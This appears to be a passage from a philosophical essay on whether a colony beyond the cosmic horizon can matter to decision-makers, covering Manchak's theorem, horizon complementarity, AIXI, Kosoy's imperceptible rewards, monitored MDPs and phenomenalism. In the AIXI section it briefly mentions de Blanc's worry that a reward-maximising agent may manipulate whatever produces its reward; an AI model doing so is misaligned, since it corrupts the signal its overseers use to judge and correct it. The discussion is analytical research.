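These are special cases, but J. B. Manchak's theorem, mentioned in the first section, covers nearly every spacetime in general relativity. Manchak (2025) sketches the proof in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*:

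1. Take a universe in which no single event has a view of everything, and list infinitely many events whose views together cover all of it.
2. Make infinitely many copies of this universe.
3. Connect the first copy to the second by a wormhole placed outside the view from the first event on the list. Connect the second to the third outside the view from the second event, and continue in the same way.

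The resulting chain differs from the original, but it contains every view that anyone in the original could have. Even if the people at home, the settlers and everyone else could compare everything they ever saw, their records would still fit both universes.

### What induction can add

The rival universes have the same local laws as ours, so we cannot eliminate them by assuming that physics works the same way everywhere. The theorem gives us reason to doubt conclusions about the universe's overall shape, including how many galaxies there are and whether some of them are duplicates. It gives us no special reason to doubt that the photon survives, because its survival depends only on local laws.

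Norton thinks that ordinary induction should rule out most of the rivals. We have never seen a wormhole of this kind, so we should not expect one. He finds this inference irresistible but cannot find anything that justifies it. "What has always been so will always be so" is false as a general rule, and simplicity is a rule of thumb that nobody has defined clearly. Some physicists argue that the universe would not stop where it could continue. But that principle would favour the 27 copies, which we should reject on grounds of simplicity.

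Norton contrasts this with a radioactive atom. We can be 99.9% sure that it will decay within ten half-lives because quantum theory gives the probability, 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, whereas general relativity gives no probabilities for what lies out of view. Norton adds that Bayesian methods would not help, because the priors would be no more secure than the principles used to choose them. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's use of code length.

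The rivals can seem contrived. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) points out that Manchak's construction introduces infinitely many holes, and looks for conditions under which observations would determine the spacetime. Linford argues that the rivals' combined probability matters, not the probability of each one, and cites work by Gordon Belot (2023) on rivals that are much less contrived.

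One might also assume that the universe is roughly uniform, an option that *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) examines. Linford replies that cosmologists now prefer to explain the uniformity we see rather than assume it. In the theory of inflation, everything we can see grew from a tiny region of the early universe, and places far outside that region may be quite different. Manchak repeats a comparison by the cosmologist George Ellis, in which an ant on a sand dune in the Sahara concludes that the whole world is made of dunes.

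None of this gives much reason to doubt that the colony's galaxy will continue to exist. It is only 12 billion light years away, in the middle of a region that astronomers have seen to be fairly uniform. They cannot strictly deduce its future, because by the time the ship arrives, matter up to about 70 billion light years from us could have affected the galaxy, and that is farther than anyone on Earth will ever see. But anything out there that could destroy the galaxy would have to be unlike anything seen so far.

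### Galaxies and their inhabitants

We should be much less confident about who lives in these galaxies than about their existence. Yudkowsky's argument works because a model of the universe can leave out the exact positions of distant particles without making worse predictions here. The laws of physics, together with matter spread roughly as evenly as it is here, imply that there will be galaxies, but whether any particular person lives in one depends on the details the model leaves out.

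People at home know much more about the colony because they sent it. They can base the 0.7 chance of success on tests of the reactor and on the reports that arrived before contact ended, though the laws still imply only a probability that the settlers will thrive. For native life in a galaxy 100 billion light years away, we would have to estimate how often life arises, and Earth is the only place where we know that it has. Even a low rate would imply inhabitants somewhere in a large enough universe, but we could not infer from it where they are or how well they live. Believing in a particular civilisation in that galaxy would therefore be belief in the additional invisible.

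### Whether the far side is a separate place

Everything so far assumes that the far side of the horizon would be an additional part of the world. Some physicists doubt this because of a puzzle about black holes. To a distant observer, nothing ever seems to fall in. Information about a falling object appears to spread over the hole's horizon and eventually come out in Hawking radiation, the faint glow that black holes give off. But an observer who falls in with the object notices nothing unusual and finds it intact inside. In quantum theory, information cannot be copied, so a single account cannot include both the intact object inside and its information in the radiation. Leonard Susskind and others proposed black hole complementarity, the idea that each observer's account is correct and the two describe the same thing.

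**Horizon complementarity** extends this idea to other horizons, including the cosmological one. *A Framework for the Landscape*, which Susskind wrote with Ben Freivogel, distinguishes two claims. The modest one, which few physicists dispute, is that physics within one observer's region is self-contained. The bold one, made for black holes, is that the radiation outside is a redundant description of what lies behind the horizon. *De Sitter Space as a Tensor Network* (2017) draws a similar contrast for cosmology. Either the regions beyond our horizon exist independently, or there is only one region's worth of information in total.

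Tom Banks argues in *A Critique of Pure String Theory* that, in an ideal de Sitter universe, observers beyond one another's horizons would each have a complete description of all the others, and that these descriptions would be equivalent. He imagines astronomers asking what became of the Sombrero galaxy after expansion carried it away. From their point of view, he says, nothing ever passes through the horizon, so they should look for the galaxy among the horizon's quantum states.

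The horizon has room for it. The standard formula for a horizon's entropy, which measures how many states it can be in, is

S = A / 4ℓ²

where A is the horizon's area and ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. With the final horizon radius of 17.3 billion light years, S is about 3 × 10¹²². The number of possible states is e raised to that power, which has more than 10¹²² digits. This is enormous but finite, and if it covers everything there is, the universe cannot contain infinitely many independent galaxies.

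*De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014) describes a complementarity picture in which the horizon effectively absorbs whatever reaches it and eventually returns it. A thriving colony beyond the horizon could therefore lead to slightly different radiation here than a dead one, so the two hypotheses would not predict exactly the same observations. The difference would be so scrambled, though, that it is hard to imagine anyone using it to find out how the settlers fared.

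### Universes that need an observer

*The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) describes a 2022 result about the algebra of observables, the collection of quantities that a measurement could determine. For a region of de Sitter space, physicists get a nontrivial algebra only if they add an observer to the model. This observer has little more than an energy with a lower limit, and it can serve as a clock.

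The same problem is worse in a closed universe, where space is finite and has no edge. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025), in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, describe fairly compelling evidence that quantum gravity allows such a universe only one possible state, which is hard to reconcile with the variety of things that happen to us. They propose that an observer's experiences still follow ordinary quantum mechanics to a very good approximation, with about e^(S_Ob) possible states, where S_Ob is the number of the observer's independent parts. The errors shrink exponentially as the observer gets larger.

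The observers in these models do not have to be conscious, so the models do not imply that things exist only if someone is there to see them. In *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026), the "observer" is a field that arises when a symmetry of spacetime breaks, much as in the Higgs mechanism of particle physics. Its presence is enough to give a closed universe more than one state, and a colony could presumably do the same. We also don't know whether our universe is closed.

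### Objections to complementarity

The bold view has its own problems. Raphael Bousso, who helped develop the single-region approach, argues in *Complementarity in the Multiverse* (2009) that one region may be too small to hold a scrambled copy of everything outside it. For instance, the interior of a small black hole cannot contain the information in a large galaxy. Bousso concludes that neither the single-region picture nor the global one is the whole truth.

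Hackl and Neiman (2014), in *Horizon complementarity in elliptic de Sitter space*, offer a different kind of counterexample. They study a version of de Sitter space in which opposite points are the same point. Quantum theory there works only within the region one observer can see, as complementarity requires. But translating one observer's description into another's loses information, because the two see different parts of the space. So the descriptions need not be redundant, even if physics can describe only one region at a time.

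The analogy is also open to doubt. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) notes that complementarity had been challenged even for black holes. *The information paradox and the locality bound* warns that de Sitter space may not be stable in a full theory of quantum gravity, in which case the horizon would not last forever. If dark energy fades away, our universe will have no permanent horizon, and this argument for a finite number of states will not apply to it.

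### Counting the same lives twice

Physicists already use complementarity to avoid counting things twice. *Relativeness in Quantum Gravity* (2014) describes the global picture as overcounting and recommends describing only what one observer can access. This advice is about physics, and applying it to value is an inference. If the far side of the horizon redescribes the near side, a utility function that added up the value in both would count the same lives twice.

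On the bold view, the settlers' lives and some unreadable pattern on Earth's horizon are the same facts, which we can recognise as lives only in the settlers' own description. We should still count the settlers, but only once, so the expected utility of the launch would still be 54. The bold view would make a much larger difference to someone who hoped to add up the welfare in infinitely many regions, because those regions would not be separate. But if Bousso or Hackl and Neiman are right that one region's description omits some of what is in the others, excluding the far side from the total could mean excluding people who appear nowhere else.

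## Utility defined by one observer's predictions

An agent that values only what it will observe can avoid these disputes about the far side of the horizon. Its values also remain well defined under any change of theory, so it doesn't need a method like de Blanc's for translating them from one model to another.

### Reward as part of what the agent perceives

The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* places in an arbitrary unknown environment. AIXI acts in cycles. After each action it receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) the example of an observation is a camera image. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value, where

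value = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · E_ν[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …]

Here ν ranges over the environments that a computer program could simulate, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The reward at step t is r_t, and γ_t is the weight of that step. The formula uses only the rewards each program returns, even if one program simulates atoms and another simulates quantum fields.

AIXI therefore values a number it receives through its reward channel. De Blanc worries that such an agent may try to manipulate whatever system produces the number. Even without manipulation, an operator who wants to reward AIXI for a thriving colony cannot tell whether the colony is still thriving after its last readable report, so from then on the rewards have to depend on something else.

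### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy keeps the link to observation but no longer requires the agent to perceive each reward as it arrives. One example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell whether it is doing well. It can find out by weighing a ball.

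Some hidden rewards make it impossible for an agent to learn which action is best. Kosoy's first example has a starting state worth 1/2, a bad state worth 0 and a good state worth 1. The agent has two buttons. On one hypothesis, the left button always leads to the good state and the right button to the bad one, and on the other hypothesis it is the reverse. The agent gets the same observation whichever button it presses, so it can never learn which one to press, even though it can always switch buttons and may know exactly what each state is worth.

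Kosoy measures this failure by **regret**, the difference between what an agent can expect to earn and what it would earn if it had known the true environment from the start. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before. An agent that knows the right button earns a total of 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ). An agent that finds the two hypotheses equally likely expects 1/2 at every step, for a total of 1/(2(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.9, the totals are 9.5 and 5, so the regret is 4.5, and no amount of experience reduces it.

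Kosoy traces the problem in this example to attaching rewards to labels inside a model that have no observable difference between them. Kosoy proposes attaching rewards instead to predictive states, which are built up one step at a time. A one-step state gives the probability of each observation after each available action. A two-step state also gives, for every action and observation, the one-step state that would follow, and so on without end. Kosoy proves that two states are the same if they give every future history the same probability under every policy.

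A small example shows which rewards this allows. Suppose an observer can point a telescope east or west, only once, and will see either light or darkness. The one-step state is a pair (x, y), the probabilities of seeing light in the east and in the west. The state is (1/2, 1/2) if a coin toss decides whether both directions are bright or both are dark, and also if it decides which one of the two is bright. With only one look, the observer could not tell these cases apart, so a reward for the two directions matching would depend on something unobservable.

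Kosoy rules out such rewards by requiring the reward function R to be affine, which means that the reward for a mixture of states is the same mixture of their rewards:

R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = p·R(θ) + (1 − p)·R(θ′)

In the telescope case, R must then have the form a + bx + cy. R must also be continuous, so events in the extremely distant future make very little difference to it.

Kosoy proves in Theorem 1 that a reward is a continuous affine function of the predictive state exactly when some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for the history it produces. The estimate is unbiased if the average score equals the reward. For example, if the reward is (x + y)/2, the observer can toss a coin to choose a direction, look that way, and score 1 for light and 0 for darkness.

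One half of the proof uses the fact that the probabilities of the outcomes mix in the same proportions as the states, so the average score does too. The far future hardly affects that average because the experiment must stop. For the other half, Kosoy approximates the reward using only the first n steps, then adds a series of ever smaller corrections that look further ahead. Each correction has its own experiment, and the agent picks one of these experiments at random and scales up its result. For a reward between 0 and 1, the scores can be kept between −2 and 2.

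The agent doesn't have to carry out the experiment. In another of Kosoy's examples, an AI called Clippy wants paperclips and uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows the metal but also ruins it. Clippy should open the shutter now and then while learning what the levers do, and afterwards keep it closed, with the paperclips out of sight inside. Kosoy's theory can therefore value a great deal that nobody looks at. (Kosoy has since developed a different theory, which attaches value to computations.)

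### Why a silent colony scores the same as a dead one

Two hypothetical situations differ only in whether the colony is thriving or dead. In both, the observer at home will never again receive a signal that depends on the colony's fate, whatever the observer does.

1. For every policy the observer could follow, every future history has the same probability in both situations.
2. A predictive state contains nothing except those probabilities, so both situations have the same predictive state, θ.
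3. A utility function of the current predictive state assigns one number to θ, so both situations score U(θ).

The proof holds for any function U of the current predictive state, even one that is discontinuous, not affine, or designed with the colony in mind. If the colony thrives with probability p, the expected score is pU(θ) + (1 − p)U(θ) = U(θ), which doesn't depend on p.

The words "whatever the observer does" include actions the observer could take but doesn't. As long as someone on Earth could still follow the ship to see how it fares, that trip is an experiment in Kosoy's sense, so a reward can depend on whether the ship is sound, even if nobody goes. But following the ship becomes impossible long before the settlers land.

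The predictive state includes the contents of the shipyard's records, because someone may read them long after contact ends. A utility function could therefore favour records of a well-built ship as a proxy for the colony itself. But it would give the same score to every colony with good records, whether or not anyone there was alive, and forged records would score as well as true ones.

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, found a similar problem with simulated agents in a hallway. The agents first explored at random and learned a model from what they observed. The experimenters then asked them to go to the middle of the hallway, where the observations are ambiguous. In the noisier of two hallways, an agent would expect the same mixture of observations whether it knew it was in the middle or had no idea where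 it was. When the experimenters attached the reward to observations, the planner rated these two situations equally and wasted moves on resetting its position. When they attached it to the hidden middle state, the planner behaved correctly once it had enough data. The agents could learn about this hidden state because it affected later observations, whereas people at home cannot learn about the colony in this way.

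### A sturdy ship and a cheap one

Suppose the colony ship has two possible designs. The sturdy one costs 1 and founds a thriving colony with probability 0.9. The cheap one costs 0 and succeeds with probability 0.1. A thriving colony is worth 100 and a dead one 0. Both ships send equally good reports for as long as anyone at home can receive them.

If utility depends on the hidden outcome, the sturdy ship has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 and the cheap one has 0.1 × 100 = 10. If it depends on the predictive state after the last message, the colony contributes the same amount, c, in every case. The sturdy ship then has an expected utility of c − 1 and the cheap one has c, so the agent picks the cheap ship, which saves 1 but lowers the colony's chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.1.

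People who choose the sturdy ship for the settlers' sake will never find out whether it worked, but their goal is still coherent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines goals over the real states of an environment, while the agent's policy has access only to observations. The paper notes that an agent can then achieve a goal without realising it.

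The predictive-state result also depends on the agent being certain that no news of the colony will ever arrive. Let q be the probability that dark energy fades away and news eventually arrives. Because Kosoy's rewards are affine, the colony counts for q times its full value. Leaving aside the constant c, the sturdy ship scores 90q − 1 and the cheap one 10q, so the sturdy ship wins when q is greater than 1/80. An agent therefore pays for good life support if it puts the chance of fading at 2%, but not if it puts it at 1%.

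Even a utility function defined by one observer's predictions needs a deadline to be continuous. A reward for good news that arrives within 60 billion years is continuous, because an experiment that waits that long will end. Without a deadline, the experiment might have to wait forever, so the reward is not continuous.

### Scoring whole histories

A defender of observation-based utility has a good reply. The predictive state leaves out the past, but the agent's history includes the fact that it sent the sturdy ship. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have generalised AIXI so that it can maximise any continuous utility function of its whole history of actions and percepts. (Without continuity there may be no best policy. If an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, it always does better by waiting one more step.)

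Let V be the hidden value, here the worth of the colony minus the cost of the ship. We can score each history h by the value to expect given that history:

U(h) = E[V | h]

Averaging over histories then gives

Σ P(h) · U(h) = Σ P(h) · E[V | h] = E[V]

and this holds for every policy. A history with the sturdy ship followed by silence scores 89, and one with the cheap ship followed by silence scores 10. The agent makes exactly the choices of someone who cares about the colony, but the input to its utility function is a list of its own actions and observations. Kosoy describes the same construction for rewards and notes that it preserves expected utility.

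The difficulty is how to fill in the 89 and the 10. If m ranges over world models,

E[V | h] = Σ P(m | h) · E[V | m, h]

The first factor requires a prior over models. The second requires models that include the colony as a hidden variable, because otherwise the expectation of V is undefined.

Observations can't correct a bad prior here. A rival model could agree with the engineers' model about every test and every readable report, but wrongly swap the two ships' prospects after contact ends. It would give the sturdy ship 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 and the cheap one 90. No evidence at home could change the relative probability of the two models, for the same reason that none could change the relative probability of the laws under which things vanish at our horizon. If someone starts with equal confidence in both models, the history with the sturdy ship scores 49 and the one with the cheap ship scores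 50, a difference equal to the cheap ship's saving of 1.

This is Kosoy's two-button example with ships in place of buttons. The engineers would object that a good weld doesn't turn bad when the ship passes the point of no reply, but they would again be appealing to the prior.

Such rivals also exist in very small systems. Shaw and colleagues construct two models with three hidden states each, which differ in how one state follows another but give the same probabilities for all observations under any sequence of actions, so even unlimited data from inside the system would not distinguish them. Shaw and colleagues conclude that predictions may be enough for planning when the goals concern observations, but don't allow one to set goals on particular hidden states.

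Once somebody has worked out a score for every history, the agent could in principle keep the table of scores and discard the model. But the scores would still depend on the assumptions of whoever computed them. If physicists later adopted a theory to which the original prior gave zero probability, the agent would keep using the old scores with no record of what they had stood for. This undermines the main attraction of valuing observations, which was that the values would survive a change of theory.

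Getting the right answer this way is also too easy. Kosoy points out that if rewards can depend on history, one can construct a reward that makes any policy optimal. A table could even score histories by whether the agent painted its ships blue. So the fact that some table yields 89 and 10 gives us no reason to think that the value comes from observations.

Another difference concerns regret. In the two-button example, the expected reward given any history is 1/2. If we score the agent by that expectation, the 4.5 points it loses through ignorance disappear, because even a fully informed agent would have to be scored as though it didn't know which state it was in. The same happens with the ships. If the rival model is true, people who send the sturdy ship lose 81 points in expectation compared with sending the cheap one, but a table based on the engineers' model still scores their history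 at 89.

### The agent's own death

An agent's death raises the same problem as the colony, because the agent observes nothing that happens afterwards. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by blocking the bullets with its body. If a dead robot receives an empty observation forever, all its possible deaths share one predictive state and one fixed reward, so the robot scores the same whether or not the client escapes.

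One solution is for the robot to expect to become a ghost that can still observe the world but no longer act. A preference for short programs might lead the robot to believe this. If it watches a room through a camera, a simple program that generates its observations might continue to generate video of the room after the robot shuts down. The client's survival would then affect the robot's predictions. Kosoy considers this a very fragile basis for sensible behaviour. In the colony example, people at home would have to expect imaginary reports.

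We could also drop the restriction to predictive states and allow many dead states that all produce the empty observation but have different rewards. This easily handles self-sacrifice and would also handle the colony. But we would lose learnability, which is roughly a guarantee that the agent's regret shrinks towards zero as it gives more weight to the long run. Kosoy proves such a guarantee for rewards that an experiment can estimate in a bounded expected time. In a simplified setting where the agent can see the state and no mistake is irreversible, average regret falls roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ. If rewards are unobservable, the agent can still maximise expected utility under its prior, but it has no guarantee of doing well in its actual environment. Similarly, people at home could launch a thousand ships past the point of no reply without learning from the results which design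 was better.

Kosoy's more hopeful suggestion is to give the agent an advisor. Dead states could have arbitrary rewards, while the rewards of living states would still depend only on predictions. The agent would rely on the advisor before doing anything irreversible. Kosoy considers a learning guarantee plausible here but leaves it for future work. Kosoy also speculates that people who die for others are following their society's advice about a world without them, but accepts that this could not explain self-sacrifice by humanity as a whole. An advisor on Earth would be of limited use to the colony, because the advisor would receive no reports either.

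Wyeth and Hutter treat death as a history that stops, and let the utility function score such histories directly. In one of their examples, action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. The first step has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If dying leaves the agent with only the rewards it has already collected, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3.

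We can adapt this to the bodyguard. Choosing action 2 once, and action 1 from then on if the agent survives, is worth 3/4. Suppose that dying at the first step would save the client, and that the designer gives a history that ends there a score of b. Choosing action 2 once is then worth 3/4 + b/2, which is better than always choosing action 1 if b is greater than 1/2. The agent will never see the client survive, so the designer has to get b from a model of what happens after the agent dies.

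### Agents that cannot always see their rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning have recently begun to study less extreme versions of this problem. In a **monitored Markov decision process**, the agent's actions earn rewards as usual, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees those rewards. Rewards the agent doesn't see still count towards its total.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pressing the button, and so without seeing the reward. But the agent has to press the button at some point to learn that this policy is best. A standard optimistic learner, which assumes that anything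 untested is excellent, keeps collecting the near coin and never finds out that it is the small one.

Some rewards stay hidden from an agent whatever it does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a human supervisor leaving the room. The task hasn't changed, but the agent no longer gets feedback. In the paper's approach, the agent considers all the reward functions it could never distinguish from the true one and plans for the worst of them. If one path leads to gold and another to either a treasure chest or a snake, and the agent can never observe which, it takes the gold.

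Their algorithm alternates between episodes in which the agent tries to observe rewards it has never seen and episodes in which it acts on what it has learned. They tested it on a grid where a treasure gives a reward of 1, a snake gives −10, and certain squares also give −10 but the agent never observes that penalty. The algorithm learned to avoid those squares, whereas the best earlier method kept visiting them. It succeeded even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time, and it needed about 30% fewer steps when the agent was given a model of the monitor in advance. On 48 benchmark tasks, it beat the earlier method on 43 and matched it on the other five.

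They also prove a limit on how long the agent will behave badly. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. When a reward can never be seen, as with the silent colony, the agent follows the worst-case rule instead of learning. The worst case for either ship is a dead colony, so the sturdy ship scores −1 and the cheap one 0. The agent therefore chooses the cheap ship, as it does under the predictive-state approach. The worst-case rule needs no prior over the unseen rewards, but it ignores everything the engineers know about the ships. If a failed colony had negative value, the agent would launch neither ship.

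A less pessimistic agent can guess the hidden rewards from the ones it sees. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained a simulated robot to water eight plants in a room. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for overwatering, but it saw these rewards only in the left half of the room. Formally, the task has no solution, because the robot's experience is consistent with the plants on the right needing no water. But the robot used a neural network to predict rewards and watered the plants in both halves about equally well.

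The experimenters then put cacti in the right half, where watering one subtracted a point from a score the robot never saw. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although they looked different in its input.

In a further test, the robot could see the rewards for both ordinary plants and cacti on the left, and the right half also contained unfamiliar kinds of plants. It watered one of these kinds about 4 times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants on the left, though the number varied widely between runs. The experimenters suggest that the robot watered this kind so often because its input code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus.

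To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They then drew ten at a time and optimised the robot's behaviour for the average of the worst five, or for the single worst. Both versions watered the overwatered kind about a fifth as often as before and gave ordinary plants somewhat more water. The method works because models that agree about familiar plants tend to disagree about strange ones. It would help less with the ships if all 500 models had learned from the same tests on Earth and made the same mistake about what happens later.

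The experimenters could count the robot's mistakes with the cacti because they had written the hidden penalty into the simulation. Nobody on Earth will be able to check how the colony is doing, although the settlers themselves will know.

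## Using the predictions of other observers

A utility function defined over home's predictions assigns the same value to a thriving colony beyond the horizon as to a dead one, but the settlers can tell the difference. Perhaps home's values could depend on what other observers see.

### The settlers' own observations

If we score each settler's predictive state and add up the scores, a thriving colony and a struggling one get different totals, even though nobody on Earth sees either. The totals differ because settlers in the thriving colony can expect harvests and grandchildren, while those in the struggling one can expect hunger.

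Whoever approves the launch has to estimate the total in advance. Averaging over world models gives

expected total = Σ_m P(m | h) · Σ_o f(θ_o)

Here h is home's history so far, m ranges over world models, and o ranges over the observers who exist according to m. θ_o is observer o's predictive state, and f turns it into a score. Two models can imply the same future observations at home even if one contains a million settlers and the other none, so home's predictions don't determine the total. Home needs a model that also specifies who is out there and what they can expect to see. If that model describes only atoms, home also needs a rule for finding the settlers among them.

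A dead colony contains no observers, so its sum has no terms and comes to 0, the same as if the ship had never left. In the launch example from the first section, replacing the failed colony's −20 with 0 raises the expected utility of launching from 54 to 60. If the −20 stood for the settlers' suffering, we can restore it by adding up experiences over whole lives, because the people who froze in the first winter were observers until they died. But if the crew died in their sleep, nobody observed the failure, and anyone who thinks this outcome is worse than never launching has to add the penalty by hand, as the designer did for the bodyguard robot. Averaging over observers would be worse than adding, because the average for a dead colony is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

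The gap doesn't affect every decision. In the choice between the sturdy ship and the cheap one, let z be the score for a colony with nobody left in it. The sturdy ship is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1z − 1, and the cheap one is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9z. The sturdy ship is better whenever z is below 98.75, so almost any sensible choice of z leads to the same decision.

The settlers could also be wrong about their surroundings in a way they can never detect. In *Defending Phenomenalism*, Pelczar (2019) imagines a barren planet where a computer feeds brains in vats the same experiences that people have here. If the settlers lived like that, and nothing they did could expose it, their predictive states would match those of people with real farms and forests. This may not matter to someone who cares only about how the settlers' lives feel, but it would matter to someone who sent the ship to plant forests.

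### A chain of observers

Other people could watch the colony from nearby. Suppose people at home also set up lookout posts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 billion light years along the ship's route. Light sent on the day the settlers land can travel at most 4.5 billion comoving light years. People at each post can still question those at the next one and get an answer, because the round trip is 4 billion light years. Those at the 10 billion light year post can see whether the colony is alive, so it would have an observer even if the settlers were dead.

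News of the landing reaches the posts at 10 and 8 billion light years, and news that leaves Earth on the same day reaches the posts at 2 and 4 billion. Neither ever reaches the post at 6 billion, so no post receives both. Relaying the messages doesn't help, because by the time news of the landing reaches the post at 8 billion light years, light can travel only another half a billion. Adding posts wouldn't help either, because news from two places on that day can meet only if the places are less than 9 billion light years apart, and Earth and the colony are 12 billion apart.

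Ord describes the same pattern on larger scales. A chain of places, each in causal contact with the next, connects any two locations in the universe, but the ends of the chain may share no past or future. If the ends are more than about 126 billion light years apart, nothing that ever happens at one shares a past or future with anything that happens at the other. Ord suggests that our descendants' overlapping views might cover the whole region that travellers from here could see, but no single observer could see all of it.

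So nobody will ever hold the combined record. We can still add up separate observers' scores on paper without anyone collecting their reports, but the sum leaves out how the fates of distant places are related. Suppose two colonies leave home in opposite directions and end up so far apart that nobody will ever hear from both. On one hypothesis, they share a reactor design that has an even chance of working, so both thrive or both fail. On the other, exactly one of the two reactors works, and nobody knows which. Each colony has an even chance of thriving on either hypothesis, so if a thriving colony scores 100 and a failed one scores 0, the expected total is 100 on both. But the chance that at least one colony thrives is 1/2 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second.

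People who regard the colonies as insurance against losing everything care a great deal about that difference. A utility function that expresses their preference has to use the joint probability of the two outcomes. That probability is part of a world model that covers both places, and no observer's predictive state contains it.

### What a visitor would see

An imaginary visitor needs no lookout post and can't die with the colony. Philosophers developed the idea of such a visitor to account for ordinary objects. In *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World* (1865), John Stuart Mill considers a sheet of white paper left on a table in another room. He argues that believing the paper is still there means believing that anyone who went back would have the same kinds of sensations. He defines matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation".

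On Mill's account, Calcutta would still exist if all its inhabitants were struck dead, because someone suddenly transported to the river there would still have the sensations of seeing it. The account also covers unwitnessed change, such as corn ripening when no one is present. Although sensations are private, the possibilities of having them are common to everyone, so settlers and people at home can talk about the same colony.

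On this view, the colony is thriving if a visitor transported to its main square would see lit windows and hear children, and dead if the visitor would find it frozen and silent. It matters that Mill's observer arrives suddenly, because nobody who leaves Earth more than about 5 billion years from now could reach the colony by travelling.

A. J. Ayer, whose test of meaning statements about the colony passed earlier, made phenomenalism a claim about language. According to EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer*, saying that a thing exists is equivalent to saying that certain sensations can be obtained. Every statement about the physical world should then translate into statements about what people experience or would experience.

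### Chisholm's objection

Roderick Chisholm argued against this kind of translation in 1948. In Bolender's reconstruction (*Factual Phenomenalism*, 1998), the argument begins with C. I. Lewis's claim that "There is a doorknob in front of me" entails that if I seem to see a doorknob and seem to reach for it, I will very probably feel one.

1. If one statement entails another, it does so whatever else is true.
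2. Suppose that I am paralysed and merely hallucinate that I am moving my arm. There may be a doorknob in front of me, and I may seem to see it and reach for it, but I will probably feel nothing.
3. So the statement about the doorknob does not entail the statement about sensations.
4. We could add that I am neither paralysed nor hallucinating. But these are physical conditions too, so the phenomenalist has to translate them into sensations, and the same problem arises again.

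Similarly, a red book doesn't look red under a strong blue light, and to require white light is to describe the physical world again.

The colony's visitor has the same problem. A visitor to a thriving colony might see no lit windows because it is noon, or because the air kills newcomers within seconds. We can specify that the visitor arrives at night and breathes what the settlers breathe, but then we have to know how the planet rotates and whether the air supply works. The visitor was supposed to let us avoid starting from such facts about the colony.

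We also have to say where the visitor is. Phenomenalists can try to define a place by a sensory route, the series of overlapping experiences that someone would have on the way there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* objects that many routes lead to the same place from different starting points, and that we understand the claim that there are penguins at the South Pole without knowing any route that would guarantee we got there. Claims about the distant past, such as that a pine tree stood on the site of someone's house in 1000 BC, are even harder for phenomenalists to analyze.

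There is a route to the colony, because passengers on the ship would have experienced one. But for anyone at home after the galaxy has moved out of reach, the route describes what they would have experienced if they had left earlier. A galaxy now 30 billion light years away was out of reach before Earth formed, so there has never been a route to it from Earth. To describe what a visitor there would see, we have to locate the visitor on a map of the universe that extends beyond the horizon.

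### The phenomenalist reply

Pelczar has the best reply to Chisholm. Lewis and Ayer treated a possibility of experience as an "if … then" statement, so they had to state the conditions. Pelczar treats the potential for an experience as a basic feature of the world. A wine glass can shatter because of how its atoms are arranged, but a radon atom has about a 50% chance of decaying within four days, and as far as physicists know nothing further explains this. Potentials for experience are supposed to be basic in the same way as the radon atom's potential to decay. For Pelczar, a gold brick is a potential for experiences that fit with the whole body of possible experience, which excludes bricks that people merely dream about. This definition doesn't mention what would happen under particular conditions, so Chisholm's argument doesn't apply to it.

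Bolender gives up translation in a different way. He holds that all the sensory facts about a world, including what people would experience, together determine all its physical facts, but that individual physical statements don't need sensory equivalents. He points out that materialists weakened their view in the same way when they stopped trying to match each kind of mental state with one kind of brain state but still held that the physical facts determine the mental ones.

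Neither reply depends on the visitor being able to reach the colony. Pelczar even considers vats that a law of nature prevents anyone from perceiving. He argues that a world with such vats still differs from ours in its potentials for experience, because people there would perceive the vats if not for that law. A horizon is a much weaker obstacle, since it hides the colony from Earth but not from the settlers. So thriving and dead colonies differ in their potentials for experience, and a utility function could score them by that difference.

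For the people at home, though, this reply recovers the colony's value by no longer relying on predictions. The potentials beyond the horizon don't affect anything they will observe. To estimate those potentials, they would need the same engineering evidence and the same prior that they would use to estimate whether the colony survives. The reply may rescue phenomenalism as a theory of what a colony is, but the colony's fate is still a hidden variable in their model.

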